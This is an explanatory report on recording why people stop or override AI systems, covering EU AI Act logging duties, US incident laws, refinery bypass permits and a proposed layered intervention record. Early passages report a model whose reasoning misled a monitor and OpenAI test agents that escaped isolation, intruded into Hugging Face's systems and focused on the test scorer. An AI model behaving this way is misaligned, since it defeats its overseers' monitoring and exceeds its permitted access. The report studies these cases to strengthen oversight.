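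A model's written reasoning can also mislead the people and systems that decide when to stop the model. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The dates matter because Anthropic's staff decided on the pauses when they thought the main problem was a badly configured test. Someone who read only the last assessment might suppose that the staff acted because they distrusted the model's reasoning.

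### Hugging Face: a justified stop with the source unknown

Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's later technical report, dates the activity to 9 to 13 July and places the last action after the security team had cut network access.

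Hugging Face acted to end the intrusion and limit the damage. It correctly believed that an unauthorized AI system was active on its network, but it did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face on a security incident that had occurred during a test of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Altman publicly acknowledged the incident the same day.

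Hugging Face was right to act without knowing the source, because an intruder with stolen credentials is dangerous whether it comes from a criminal, a government or a laboratory's test. But not knowing limited what the stop could achieve. Hugging Face could close off its own network, but only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and Hugging Face had no way of knowing that it should call OpenAI.

SecurityBrief UK, a trade news site, reports that the company used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The victim's logs still could not show the intruder's purpose. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had evaded the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity tests, and that their actions were misaligned with the tasks they had been given.

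Early accounts described one system straying in pursuit of a test goal. According to Perez's summary, later investigations found about 1,200 agents, 700 of which joined the attack, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face did not later have to correct its reason for acting, because its first disclosure had described what it saw without guessing who was responsible.

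### OpenAI: training on hold while the company investigated

Axios reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company's largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 21 August. Altman told Heath that OpenAI was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

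Altman's phrase expresses a general concern, and the timing suggests what prompted it, but the phrase doesn't specify the behaviour, the model's likely capacity for harm, or what finding would allow the run to continue. He could have believed that the model in training was already dangerous, or that it was probably safe but the company could not yet tell.

The second belief would be a good reason to stop. If the chemical plant operator who distrusted her gauge later learned that the temperature had been normal, she would not have been mistaken, because she never claimed it was high. A company that pauses training under uncertainty likewise needs to record the uncertainty, because a reassuring result may otherwise make the pause look like a false alarm.

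OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which Heath reports added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This suggests the purpose was partly to make continued training safer, as it was at Anthropic.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

These cases are prominent, and three involve leading AI developers. Perez, who also surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI, looked for stops in a much larger set of incidents. He began with some 1,400 cases of harm involving AI and kept 1,213. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the cases, using rules he had set in advance. They found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases, which leaves roughly 240 with one.

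According to the study, when someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act. For physical harms and for agents, which take actions on their own, it was mostly the technical means.

Fixing the rules in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the definitions to suit the results, and using two models from different laboratories reduces the influence of one model's quirks. But both models can misread a vague report in the same way. If a journalist describes a harmful chatbot and doesn't mention that the company switched it off the next day, two careful coders will wrongly agree that there was no stop.

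The choice of cases probably also raises the 80% figure, because a stop that works early enough prevents the harm and may keep the case out of a collection of harmful incidents. In Anthropic's February rollback, for example, no outsider was hurt, and the public account came from the company months later. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often reports of AI harm mention a stop, but not of how often people stop AI systems that are going wrong.

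A public record can easily be missed. Perez's own October article on the June order describes the government's letter as unpublished, almost four months after Bloomberg published it.

Incident reports show who stopped a system, or what was missing when nobody did, better than they show what people believed. A reporter can often learn that a company withdrew a product after complaints, but usually needs a later statement from the company to learn whether its managers thought the product was dangerous or only embarrassing.

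The reasons for failing to stop something are even less likely to be on record. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a railway station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, though two briefly tried to pull him free. He died ten days later. The surveillance video showed that nobody pressed the button, but not whether the riders failed to see it, misunderstood the danger or thought only staff could use it. Clearer signs would help if riders missed the button or thought they weren't allowed to use it, but investigators would have to ask them to find out which reason applied.

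## What laws and standards require AI intervention logs to contain

The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to have a stop function and keep automatic logs, but none of its main provisions on stopping, logging or reporting incidents requires anyone to record why a person stopped or overrode a system. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report certain dangerous incidents, but a stop does not count as such an incident. Researchers have proposed fuller logs, though most of their proposals also leave out the operator's reason.

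### The AI Act's provisions and their dates

Most of the relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. A provider develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer uses it.

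| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Enable people to oversee, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend a system that may present a risk, and report this |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months |
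| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents |

The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU postponed much of it, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

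The EU now regulates factory machines separately. The European Commission must add requirements for AI safety components to the EU's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on oversight, logs and incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which applies from August 2026 according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 may have little effect before then.

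### What the logs must show

Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants. A recruiter notices that it puts nearly everyone over 50 near the bottom. She believes it is discriminating by age and presses the stop button.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Pressing stop would probably qualify, since it suggests that something may be wrong. But Article 12 does not mention stops, overrides or the reasons for them.

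The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The provider must supply a working stop function, but Article 14 does not require a record of who used it or why.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) nevertheless treats Article 14 as the stronger argument for a fuller record. A bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 without showing that effective oversight was possible. In the recruiter's case, an entry reading "stop, 10:42" would show that the button worked but not whether she had understood the rankings. A careful provider therefore has good reason to record more, but the Act does not clearly require it to. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and human oversight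 as separate duties.

Article 12 requires logs to identify individual people only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The log must identify the people involved in this check and record the period of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match. If one of them rejects the match, the log should name that person but need not give the reason, such as a scar on the wrong cheek. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

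Even recording the overseer's name can take substantial work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added a logging tool to its AI products so that developers could trace each request sent to a language model. The logs identified the organisation using the product but not the individual overseer. To identify the overseer, the company would have had to change its login and logging systems, which might have conflicted with data privacy.

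### Suspending a system and keeping the evidence

The duty to suspend a risky system comes closest to requiring a reason. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a system, and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national regulator (the market surveillance authority), if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions.

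Article 26 does not specify what this notice must contain. The recruiter's employer would write it, and would almost certainly have to mention age discrimination. But if managers checked the rankings themselves before suspending the system, they might report their own findings and leave out what the recruiter had noticed.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs only if the system generates them automatically and the deployer controls them. If the recruiter explained her decision in an email to a colleague, the article would not require the employer to keep the email.

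*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for checking compliance with the Act, gives the same six-month minimum for providers under Article 19. A deployer that keeps its logs for only six months could delete them before an investigation begins. Inspectors first visited Vanderbilt, for example, ten months after the fatal override there. Deployers may need to keep logs longer if the system's purpose requires it, but data protection law can also require a different period.

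### Reports of serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

Other serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Age discrimination in hiring might count as such a breach, so the recruiter's stop could appear in a report. If she had stopped the system before it affected any applicant, there might be nothing to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition of a serious incident does not include near misses.

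After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Article 73 has no matching rule for human evidence, such as a duty to take a prompt statement from the person who intervened, although that person's memory will change.

The Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers what went wrong, its effects and its probable cause. To identify who was operating the system at the time, the provider can tick "Professional user" or describe someone else. The form has a space for remedial actions but no question about whether anyone stopped the system, who did so or why. A provider could include these details in the general description, much as an American nuclear company can include an operator's thinking in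 its narrative even when it isn't required to.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event. It cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and market prices collapsed within minutes. A trader who stopped one program in such a crash could be right about the danger but wrong to believe the program caused it. A form designed around one faulty system has no obvious place to record that belief.

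The July amendment gave the EU's AI Office a more direct way to learn why people stopped or overrode AI systems. The office now supervises certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National regulators still supervise most AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

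During an inspection, the office's officials may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. They could ask an employee's reasons for stopping a system, if relevant to the inspection. The office can also order a company to keep documents. However, staff would be giving their explanations after the event, and the risk of company fines for misleading answers may make them more guarded as well as more accurate.

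### Draft standards and technical checklists

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) says the Act gives providers limited operational guidance, and it offers a checklist to help fill the gap. European technical standards are meant to supply more detail. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

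Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* lists two draft standards that deal with logging. They are the European prEN 18229-1, which covers AI logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC DIS 24970.

According to Data Protection Report, the AI Act standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management had reached public enquiry by May 2026, the stage at which outsiders can comment on a draft. Most of the others were still in preparation. If the European logging standard eventually includes a field for the reason behind a stop, the field could have more influence than any academic proposal, because providers would have a legal incentive to use it.

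OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, has a checklist for AI systems. *Agentic process evidence* quotes its requirement for audit logs of security-critical actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative. The logs must show who approved the action, when, with what settings and with what result. Article 12 does not require an approver's name for most systems, so the checklist is stricter on this point. But it is aimed at approvals rather than stops and does not require the approver's reason.

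The software in *ComplianceAtlas* flags logs that lack an operator's identity, a timestamp or a reference to the input. It treats the operator's identity as mandatory in general, which goes further than the wording of Article 12. It separately checks whether people can disregard, override and reverse the system's output in time. A company could pass all these checks without recording why someone disregarded, overrode or reversed an output.

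### Laws outside the EU

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the definition, which New York's RAISE Act also adopted. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
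- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

In California the developer must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

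Only the last kind of event can occur without harm. A developer that stopped a model before it hurt anyone would have no loss of control to report under this definition, however serious the danger had seemed. A developer that stopped a model for deceiving staff might have to report the deception, and that report could reveal the reason for the stop.

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could restart.

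South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, and members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Perez argues that the term "kill switch" makes stopping an AI system sound like a purely technical problem. Lawmakers also have to decide who may stop a system and what evidence would justify it.

If a law set such a standard of evidence, a record of what the operator believed would help show whether they had met it, as it would for American nuclear staff who depart from their licence in an emergency. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence required to justify a stop. That evidence could help them judge whether the danger was real, but they would also need the operator's account to learn how the operator had interpreted it.

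### Proposals for better logs

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs miss failures in how people and AI systems work together. These logs usually contain inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors. The paper proposes adding six kinds of information, which might look like this for the recruiter.

| Proposed field | Possible entry |
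|---|---|
| Authority transition | The recruiter took over the ranking from the system |
| Declared and observed role | The system was meant to advise, but staff had been following its rankings automatically |
| Oversight checkpoint | Nobody had reviewed the previous shortlist |
| Repair episode | The recruiter had corrected the system's reading of "recent experience" |
| Grounding signal | The system had restated the job requirements and the recruiter had agreed |
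| Final decision ownership | The recruiter was responsible for the shortlist |

These entries would show who took control and whether anyone had been checking the system. For example, an investigator could learn from the second entry that the company had stopped treating the system as an adviser long before the recruiter intervened. But none of the fields records her reason or belief. A repair episode might show what she thought was wrong if she had tried to correct the system first, but she could press stop without explaining anything to it.

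The paper illustrates its fields with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. These examples show what the fields could capture, but not whether busy staff would fill them in accurately.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on why an AI agent acted as it did, adapting methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It divides causes into system factors, such as flawed training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions on a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To test these explanations, investigators would need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

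One of the framework's examples is an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine became unusable. The activity log, including the agent's written reasoning, could help explain the changes. But the framework covers the agent's cognitive errors, not the user's. If the user had stopped the agent halfway through, investigators might have pages of the agent's reasoning but no record of what had alarmed the user. The agent's reasoning might not explain its actions either, as Anthropic found when it investigated Mythos 5.

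Sidhu and colleagues also propose preserving information about the organisation, including its approval procedures, its documented safeguards and how staff raise concerns with managers. When one person decides on a stop and another carries it out, this information could help investigators identify whose belief to ask about.

The same paper contains a good argument for recording what people notice. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If someone catches a problem the monitors missed, a note of what they saw could help engineers improve the monitors. An entry that shows only the time of the stop would be much less useful.

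A log is also poor evidence if someone could have changed it after the event. The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool for this purpose, proposes attaching a digital signature to every action an AI agent takes. The agent has no access to the signing key, and each signature links to the one before it, so any later alteration would be visible. Engineers could protect an operator's note in the same way to show that nobody had rewritten it once the outcome was known, although the signature would not show that the note was true.

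### Privacy, surveillance of workers, and cost

A detailed log may contain information about people who had no part in the intervention. The recruiter might mention an applicant's age or illness to explain what looked wrong. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns even if organisations replace names with codes, because attackers may still be able to identify the people. Ezell and colleagues offer a partial solution by separating what goes into an incident report from what companies keep for investigators to request, so sensitive details need not be in every report.

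The AI Act requires both a stop and the deletion of data in one situation. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or similar body. If authorisation is refused, they must immediately stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use, but the police file must still document each use. Under the Act, privacy can therefore sometimes outweigh keeping all the evidence.

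The surveillance objection is that an employer could use a log of every override by name to rank its operators. If the recruiter knew that managers regarded frequent overrides as a sign of poor performance, she might accept the AI's rankings even when she doubted them. That would worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Article 14 is partly meant to counter.

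The AI Act offers limited protection against this. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before workers become subject to a high-risk system, but Article 26 does not expressly require employers to tell overseers how they will use a log of interventions. The AI Office may use information it collects through its new powers only for the purposes of the Act, but this limit does not apply to an employer that already has the same log. The provisions on logging and oversight also contain nothing like the aviation rules that limit the use of pilots' statements, a protection that RaDonda Vaught also lacked.

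It is reasonable to object that a long form for every override would take too much money and staff time. Companies may have to rebuild their logging systems, and Sidhu and colleagues note that staff already spend considerable time checking automatic alerts. For routine overrides, much of the extra effort would probably produce poor answers, as it did in the hospital studies. For the rarer emergency stop, the operator can record what they saw and feared in one sentence, in less than a minute. That is little effort compared with an investigation in which investigators have to guess, but operators will write the sentence honestly only if they trust their employer with it.

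## A form for recording an intervention, with a worked example

A good record of an intervention separates what the machine did, what the operator thought at the time and what everyone learned later. It can do this in four layers: the event record, an on-the-spot account, a later account given within hours, and the investigators' reconstruction. People may add to a layer but never overwrite it. The EU's AI Act clearly requires only part of the event record. Refineries, hospitals and police forces already use versions of the other parts, but the combination is untested.

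| Layer | What it contains | Confusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event record | The command, its time and the state it left the system in | A complete stop with a pause or a half-finished one |
| Event record | A copy of what the operator's screen showed | What the machine had stored with what the operator could see |
| Event record | The person who acted, from a personal log-in | The person at the control with the owner of an open account |
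| On-the-spot account | What the person wanted to achieve | An emergency with a routine shutdown |
| On-the-spot account | What seemed to be happening, and how sure they were | A firm belief with a precaution |
| On-the-spot account | Whether they meant to use that control | A decision with a slip |
| Later account | What they noticed, what else they considered and who decided | The person who acted with the person who gave the order |
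| Later account | Anything added after they saw the event record | Memory with later knowledge |
| Reconstruction | Whether the danger was real | A correct response with a mistake |
| Reconstruction | Whether the belief was reasonable | A false belief with a careless one |

The stop must never depend on completing the form. The control should work at once, for anyone, without a log-in or a reason. The system should display a question only after it has confirmed that it is stopping, and the operator must be able to ignore the question and deal with the emergency.

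### Bypass permits: a reason before the act

Staff can fill in a form before some overrides. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic safety systems that close valves or stop pumps when a reading passes a limit. Staff sometimes switch off part of such a system, which is called a bypass, for example to repair a sensor. The international standard IEC 61511 requires plants to authorise every bypass, log it and show that it is active, according to the trade site Instrumentation Tools. The standard also covers time limits and substitute protection, as Elliott explains in *A bypass by any name is risky*, written for the equipment maker Schneider Electric.

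Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* reproduces a bypass form from TOTAL's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Staff must write a reason, tick a type of bypass (maintenance, procedural, operation or instrument failure) and say whether the equipment will lose its relief protection. The equipment's owner, the installer and the shift supervisor each have a space to sign or give their name. Another box shows whether the supervisor told an operator to sign instead, so the form separates the person who signed from the person who decided. After 60 hours, or five shifts, someone has to justify an extension or put other protection in place.

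The refinery's rules also require an operator who suspects a faulty instrument to find other signs of the fault before bypassing it, even if the instrument has been unreliable in the past. Nobody may use a bypass to get through a disturbance whose cause is unknown. The form has no separate space for the other signs, though, so an operator could write "instrument fault" without saying how they knew. Adding the question "What else did you check?" would fix this.

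An explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers in August 2008 after operators had bypassed an automatic lock. The plant broke down leftover pesticide in a vessel of hot solvent, and the lock kept the feed valve shut until the solvent reached about 135°C. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the habit of bypassing the lock to a weak heater. Operators told the agency that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some of them therefore bypassed the lock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and relied on the heat of the reaction to warm it the rest of the way.

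On 28 August the crew fed pesticide into a vessel that nobody had filled with solvent or heated. They bypassed the lock again, and this time the pesticide built up instead of breaking down. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m. An entry for this bypass would have looked the same as an entry for an earlier one, although the operators' usual reason for bypassing the lock no longer applied.

Staff could not tell the CSB who had decided to go ahead. Supervisors commonly left their log-ins open so that operators could bypass troublesome protections, so even a complete log of accounts would have shown the wrong names. Nobody recorded the missing solvent in the shift log, and the night crew did not tell the day crew that the feed had started. A day-shift operator thought the vessel was still empty and so did not take the required sample. The CSB concluded that a proper handover would most likely have prevented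 the accident.

The CSB's accounts differ on what managers knew. Its full report says managers were unaware that some operators bypassed critical protections, while a CSB press release says managers knew about earlier bypasses. Signed permits would have settled whether managers knew, and a series of permits reading "heater cannot reach 135" might also have persuaded someone to repair the heater.

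Permits also have gaps. At Port Arthur, staff don't have to do the risk assessment for certain bypasses during a start-up, because the start-up procedure should already include the necessary checks. But Bayer's crew, which was also starting up, had skipped the checks in its own procedure.

A delay is acceptable for a bypass because the plant is still protected while people fill in the form, but the danger may grow with every second that an emergency stop is delayed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that an immediate halt can also be hazardous if a robot is balancing or supporting a person. Such a robot needs a control that brings it to a safe position, and operators should still be able to use it without giving a reason first.

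### Break-glass access: a reason without an approver

Hospitals have a compromise between requiring approval and allowing unexplained access. A clinician who lacks permission to open a patient's file can "break the glass", as with a fire alarm. The clinician states a reason, the file opens at once, and the hospital can review the entry later. Nobody has to approve the access first, so an unconscious patient doesn't have to wait for an administrator.

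Røstad and Edsberg examined the logs of one such system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). They found that staff used the exception too often for its use to be considered exceptional. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of the reasons were standard or uninformative. The informative reasons did indicate what access staff needed in their ordinary work.

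Companies that run their systems in the cloud keep emergency accounts for when the normal log-in fails. Microsoft advises its customers to have at least two, and to set an alert for every use. The alert notifies a second person within minutes, while the user still remembers why they needed the account. If several administrators share an account, its name does not identify who used it, so the company needs another record, such as a note of who took the security key from the safe.

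An AI company could use the same arrangement when staff want to switch off a monitor or restart a stopped agent. Both acts remove a protection, so it is fair to require a typed reason first, and alerting a colleague makes it harder for staff to type nonsense unnoticed.

### The reason given in seconds

The simplest prompt after an emergency stop is a request for a voice note, like Tesla's, with the question "What did you think was happening?" The system should keep the audio as well as a transcript, because automatic transcription makes errors and a transcript loses the speaker's tone.

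Some operators cannot speak freely, or work in too much noise. They need a short menu:

- I thought there was danger
- I could not tell whether it was safe
- This was a planned stop
- I used the wrong control
- Not sure

The second option is for someone like the chemical plant operator who distrusted her temperature gauge. "I used the wrong control" lets the operator report a slip, which Tesla's menus could not identify. "Not sure" gives a hurried person a true answer to choose. Without one, they may do what many hospital staff did and choose whichever answer clears the screen. If the operator ignores the prompt, the system should store a blank and never fill in a default.

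Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, recommends that companies document how people intervene in AI systems and have employees comment on their reasons, to find out when a system needs a permanent change. For example, some lorry drivers switch off their automatic braking near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in can trigger it unnecessarily. A single comment about this would prove little, but if many drivers gave the same reason at the same entrances, engineers would know where to investigate. Herrmann acknowledges that no empirical studies had yet derived requirements of this kind, so his recommendation is based on argument.

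He also suggests that an AI system could explain the action a person has just interrupted, to help them decide whether to restart it. But this could make the record less reliable. If the system announces "I was only removing duplicates" before the operator has given her reason, nobody can tell whether that reason describes what she believed when she stopped it or what she has just heard. The explanation should normally come after her answer. If she needs it sooner for safety, the event record should include the time it appeared.

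### The later account and the order of evidence

A few seconds of speech will leave out most of what the operator noticed, so the later account should follow within hours, preferably before the end of the shift. One suitable way to interview the operator is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed partly by interviewing fire commanders and described in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989).

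The interviewer goes over the same event several times. On the first pass, the person tells the story without interruption. The two of them then build a timeline and mark the points where the person made a decision or changed their mind about the situation. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw and heard, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered doing. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner might have done.

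Klein and colleagues designed the method to draw out expert knowledge, not to establish what happened in an accident. The early passes suit an intervention well because they cover what the person was paying attention to, which people report fairly reliably. Answers to the "what if" questions tend to be guesses, so they belong under a separate heading.

Police forces have argued over whether officers should watch their own body-camera video before giving an account. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy* (2015), Dawes and colleagues had a small group of officers act out scenarios and write reports from memory. The reports became more accurate after the officers watched the video and corrected them.

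That experiment is good evidence that video corrects errors about events. But it measured accuracy by agreement with the footage, which cannot show what an officer believed. Watching the video may even make his account of that belief less accurate. An officer who sees that a suspect was holding a phone may find it hard to recall how certain he was that it was a gun. *The Illusion of Accuracy* (2017), by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the research group Upturn, recommends that officers write a first report before watching the video and a supplementary one afterwards. This keeps the benefit that Dawes and colleagues found and preserves the original account.

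The same order suits operators, who should describe the event first, then see the event record, then add whatever they wish with a new timestamp. Interviewers should tell them beforehand that some differences between their account and the record are normal, so that nobody treats an ordinary lapse of memory as a lie.

The Bayer accident illustrates what could be lost if investigators show an operator the plant's data before asking what he believed. The operator at the controls told the CSB he had believed the vessel's heater was working, because the temperature was rising much as he expected. In fact a closed valve had cut off the heater's steam, and the heat came from a reaction that was running out of control. The plant's computer data wrongly indicated that steam was flowing. If investigators had shown him those data first, he could have cited the steam reading as a reason for his belief,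 and they might not have been able to tell whether he had relied on it at the time.

The reconstruction needs similar care. When the pressure alarm sounded, the same operator suspected a blocked vent pipe and asked two colleagues, the two men who died, to check it. The CSB was later told that a blockage was impossible because the pipework was too new for deposits to have formed. But vents on the old vessel had often blocked and raised the pressure. An investigator who recorded only that the belief was wrong would miss how natural it was. To limit hindsight bias, a company could ask someone who does not know the outcome to judge whether the belief was reasonable, using only the saved screen and the accounts given before anyone knew the truth.

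### An AI agent that seemed to be deleting customers

In an invented case, a retailer asks an AI agent to "clean up the customer table". The table has many duplicate records because customers have registered twice. The agent copies any details missing from the main record out of each duplicate, then deletes the duplicate. The operator on duty did not set the task. Her screen shows the number of deletions but not the copying.

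At 14:03 the count is about 500. When she looks again four minutes later, it has passed 1,100. She read that morning that the previous night's backup had failed, so she thinks anything the agent deletes is gone for good, and she stops it.

| Layer and time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event record, 14:07:05 | Screen shows "Customer records deleted: 1,176" |
| Event record, 14:07:18 | Stop command from the operator's account |
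| Event record, 14:07:19 | Agent halted; 1,213 duplicates copied, 1,212 deleted |
| On-the-spot account, 14:07:31 | "It's deleting customers and I don't know why. I stopped it to save the rest." Menu: "I thought there was danger" |
| Later account, 15:20 | She thought the deletions were permanent because of the failed backup. She considered asking the agent what it was doing, but it would have gone on deleting. She remembers a count of about 2,000 |
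| Addition after seeing the event record, 15:55 | "I can see now that it copied the details first. My screen only showed deletions." |
| Reconstruction, two days later | No customer was lost. The stop was a mistake based on a reasonable belief |

The event record has to cover more than the stop. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep details of an agent's tools before, during and after it uses them. Here those details include the one duplicate that the agent had copied but not yet deleted, so the engineers know exactly where to resume. They also include a copy of every deleted record, which the database tool kept for 30 days. The operator wrongly believed that the agent was deleting real customers and, because she did not know about these copies, that nobody could get them back.

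Investigators used the copies to compare all 1,212 deleted records with the ones that remained. Every deleted record was a duplicate, and no details were missing. They then gave the saved screen, the agent's instruction and the message about the backup to four of the operator's colleagues, who did not know how the case ended. Three said they would have stopped the agent. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but their answers make it hard to call the operator careless.

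The operator also misremembered the number of deletions as 2,000, when the screen had shown 1,176. The investigators left her figure in the later account and noted the difference in the reconstruction. If they had corrected it, a reader would not know that her memory of the numbers was unreliable and might place too much trust in other figures she gave.

If the company had kept only the event record and the outcome, a manager would have read that an operator interrupted a job that was going perfectly. By then the operator might have said only that the clean-up "looked a bit odd". Her words from 14:07:31 show that she thought customers' data was disappearing, and the saved screen shows why. If the agent really had been deleting customers, she could have said the same thing, and only the reconstruction would be different.

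The record also leads to better repairs. The company can show copying and deletion side by side, write clearer instructions for the agent, and tell operators about the 30-day copies. It should not train the agent to avoid removing duplicates, which might happen if it treated every stop as a penalty.

### Clocks, log-ins and linked entries

These layers are useful only if people can trust the times, names and wording in them. Suppose one computer timestamps the stop and another timestamps an alarm. If each clock is accurate to within one second, the two could be two seconds apart. An alarm stamped 14:07:17 might then have sounded after a stop stamped 14:07:18, and nobody could tell from the timestamps whether the operator was responding to it. Computers can keep their clocks together by checking a common time source, and the record should include the last measured clock error.

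*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends synchronised times for the same reason. It also recommends recording who or what was in control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the new controller had really taken over. In the retailer's case, the last item would show whether anyone was looking after the database after the agent halted.

Recording who intervened requires personal log-ins, which fail easily, as the Bayer plant's open accounts show. Staff share accounts when logging in is slow, so a badge that opens a session with one tap is better than a long password. The stop button should still work for someone with no badge. That person can enter their name afterwards, and the system can mark it as unconfirmed.

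To protect the wording, engineers can link the entries with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one comma gives a completely different code. The system calculates each entry's code from its text together with the code of the entry before:

new code = hash(text of this entry + previous code)

With invented four-character codes, much shorter than real ones, three of the retailer's entries would look like this.

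| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:07:18, stop command | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | 14:07:31, "It's deleting customers..." | 4f1a | 92c7 |
| 3 | 15:20, later account | 92c7 | d05e |

If a manager rewrites entry 2 a week later as "Stopped as a precaution", anyone who repeats the calculation will get a different code, perhaps 31b8, while entry 3 still contains 92c7. The manager could hide the change by recalculating the codes for both entries, but that would also change the final code. The company should therefore regularly send the latest code to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. An auditor who holds d05e can detect the forgery without having read the entries.

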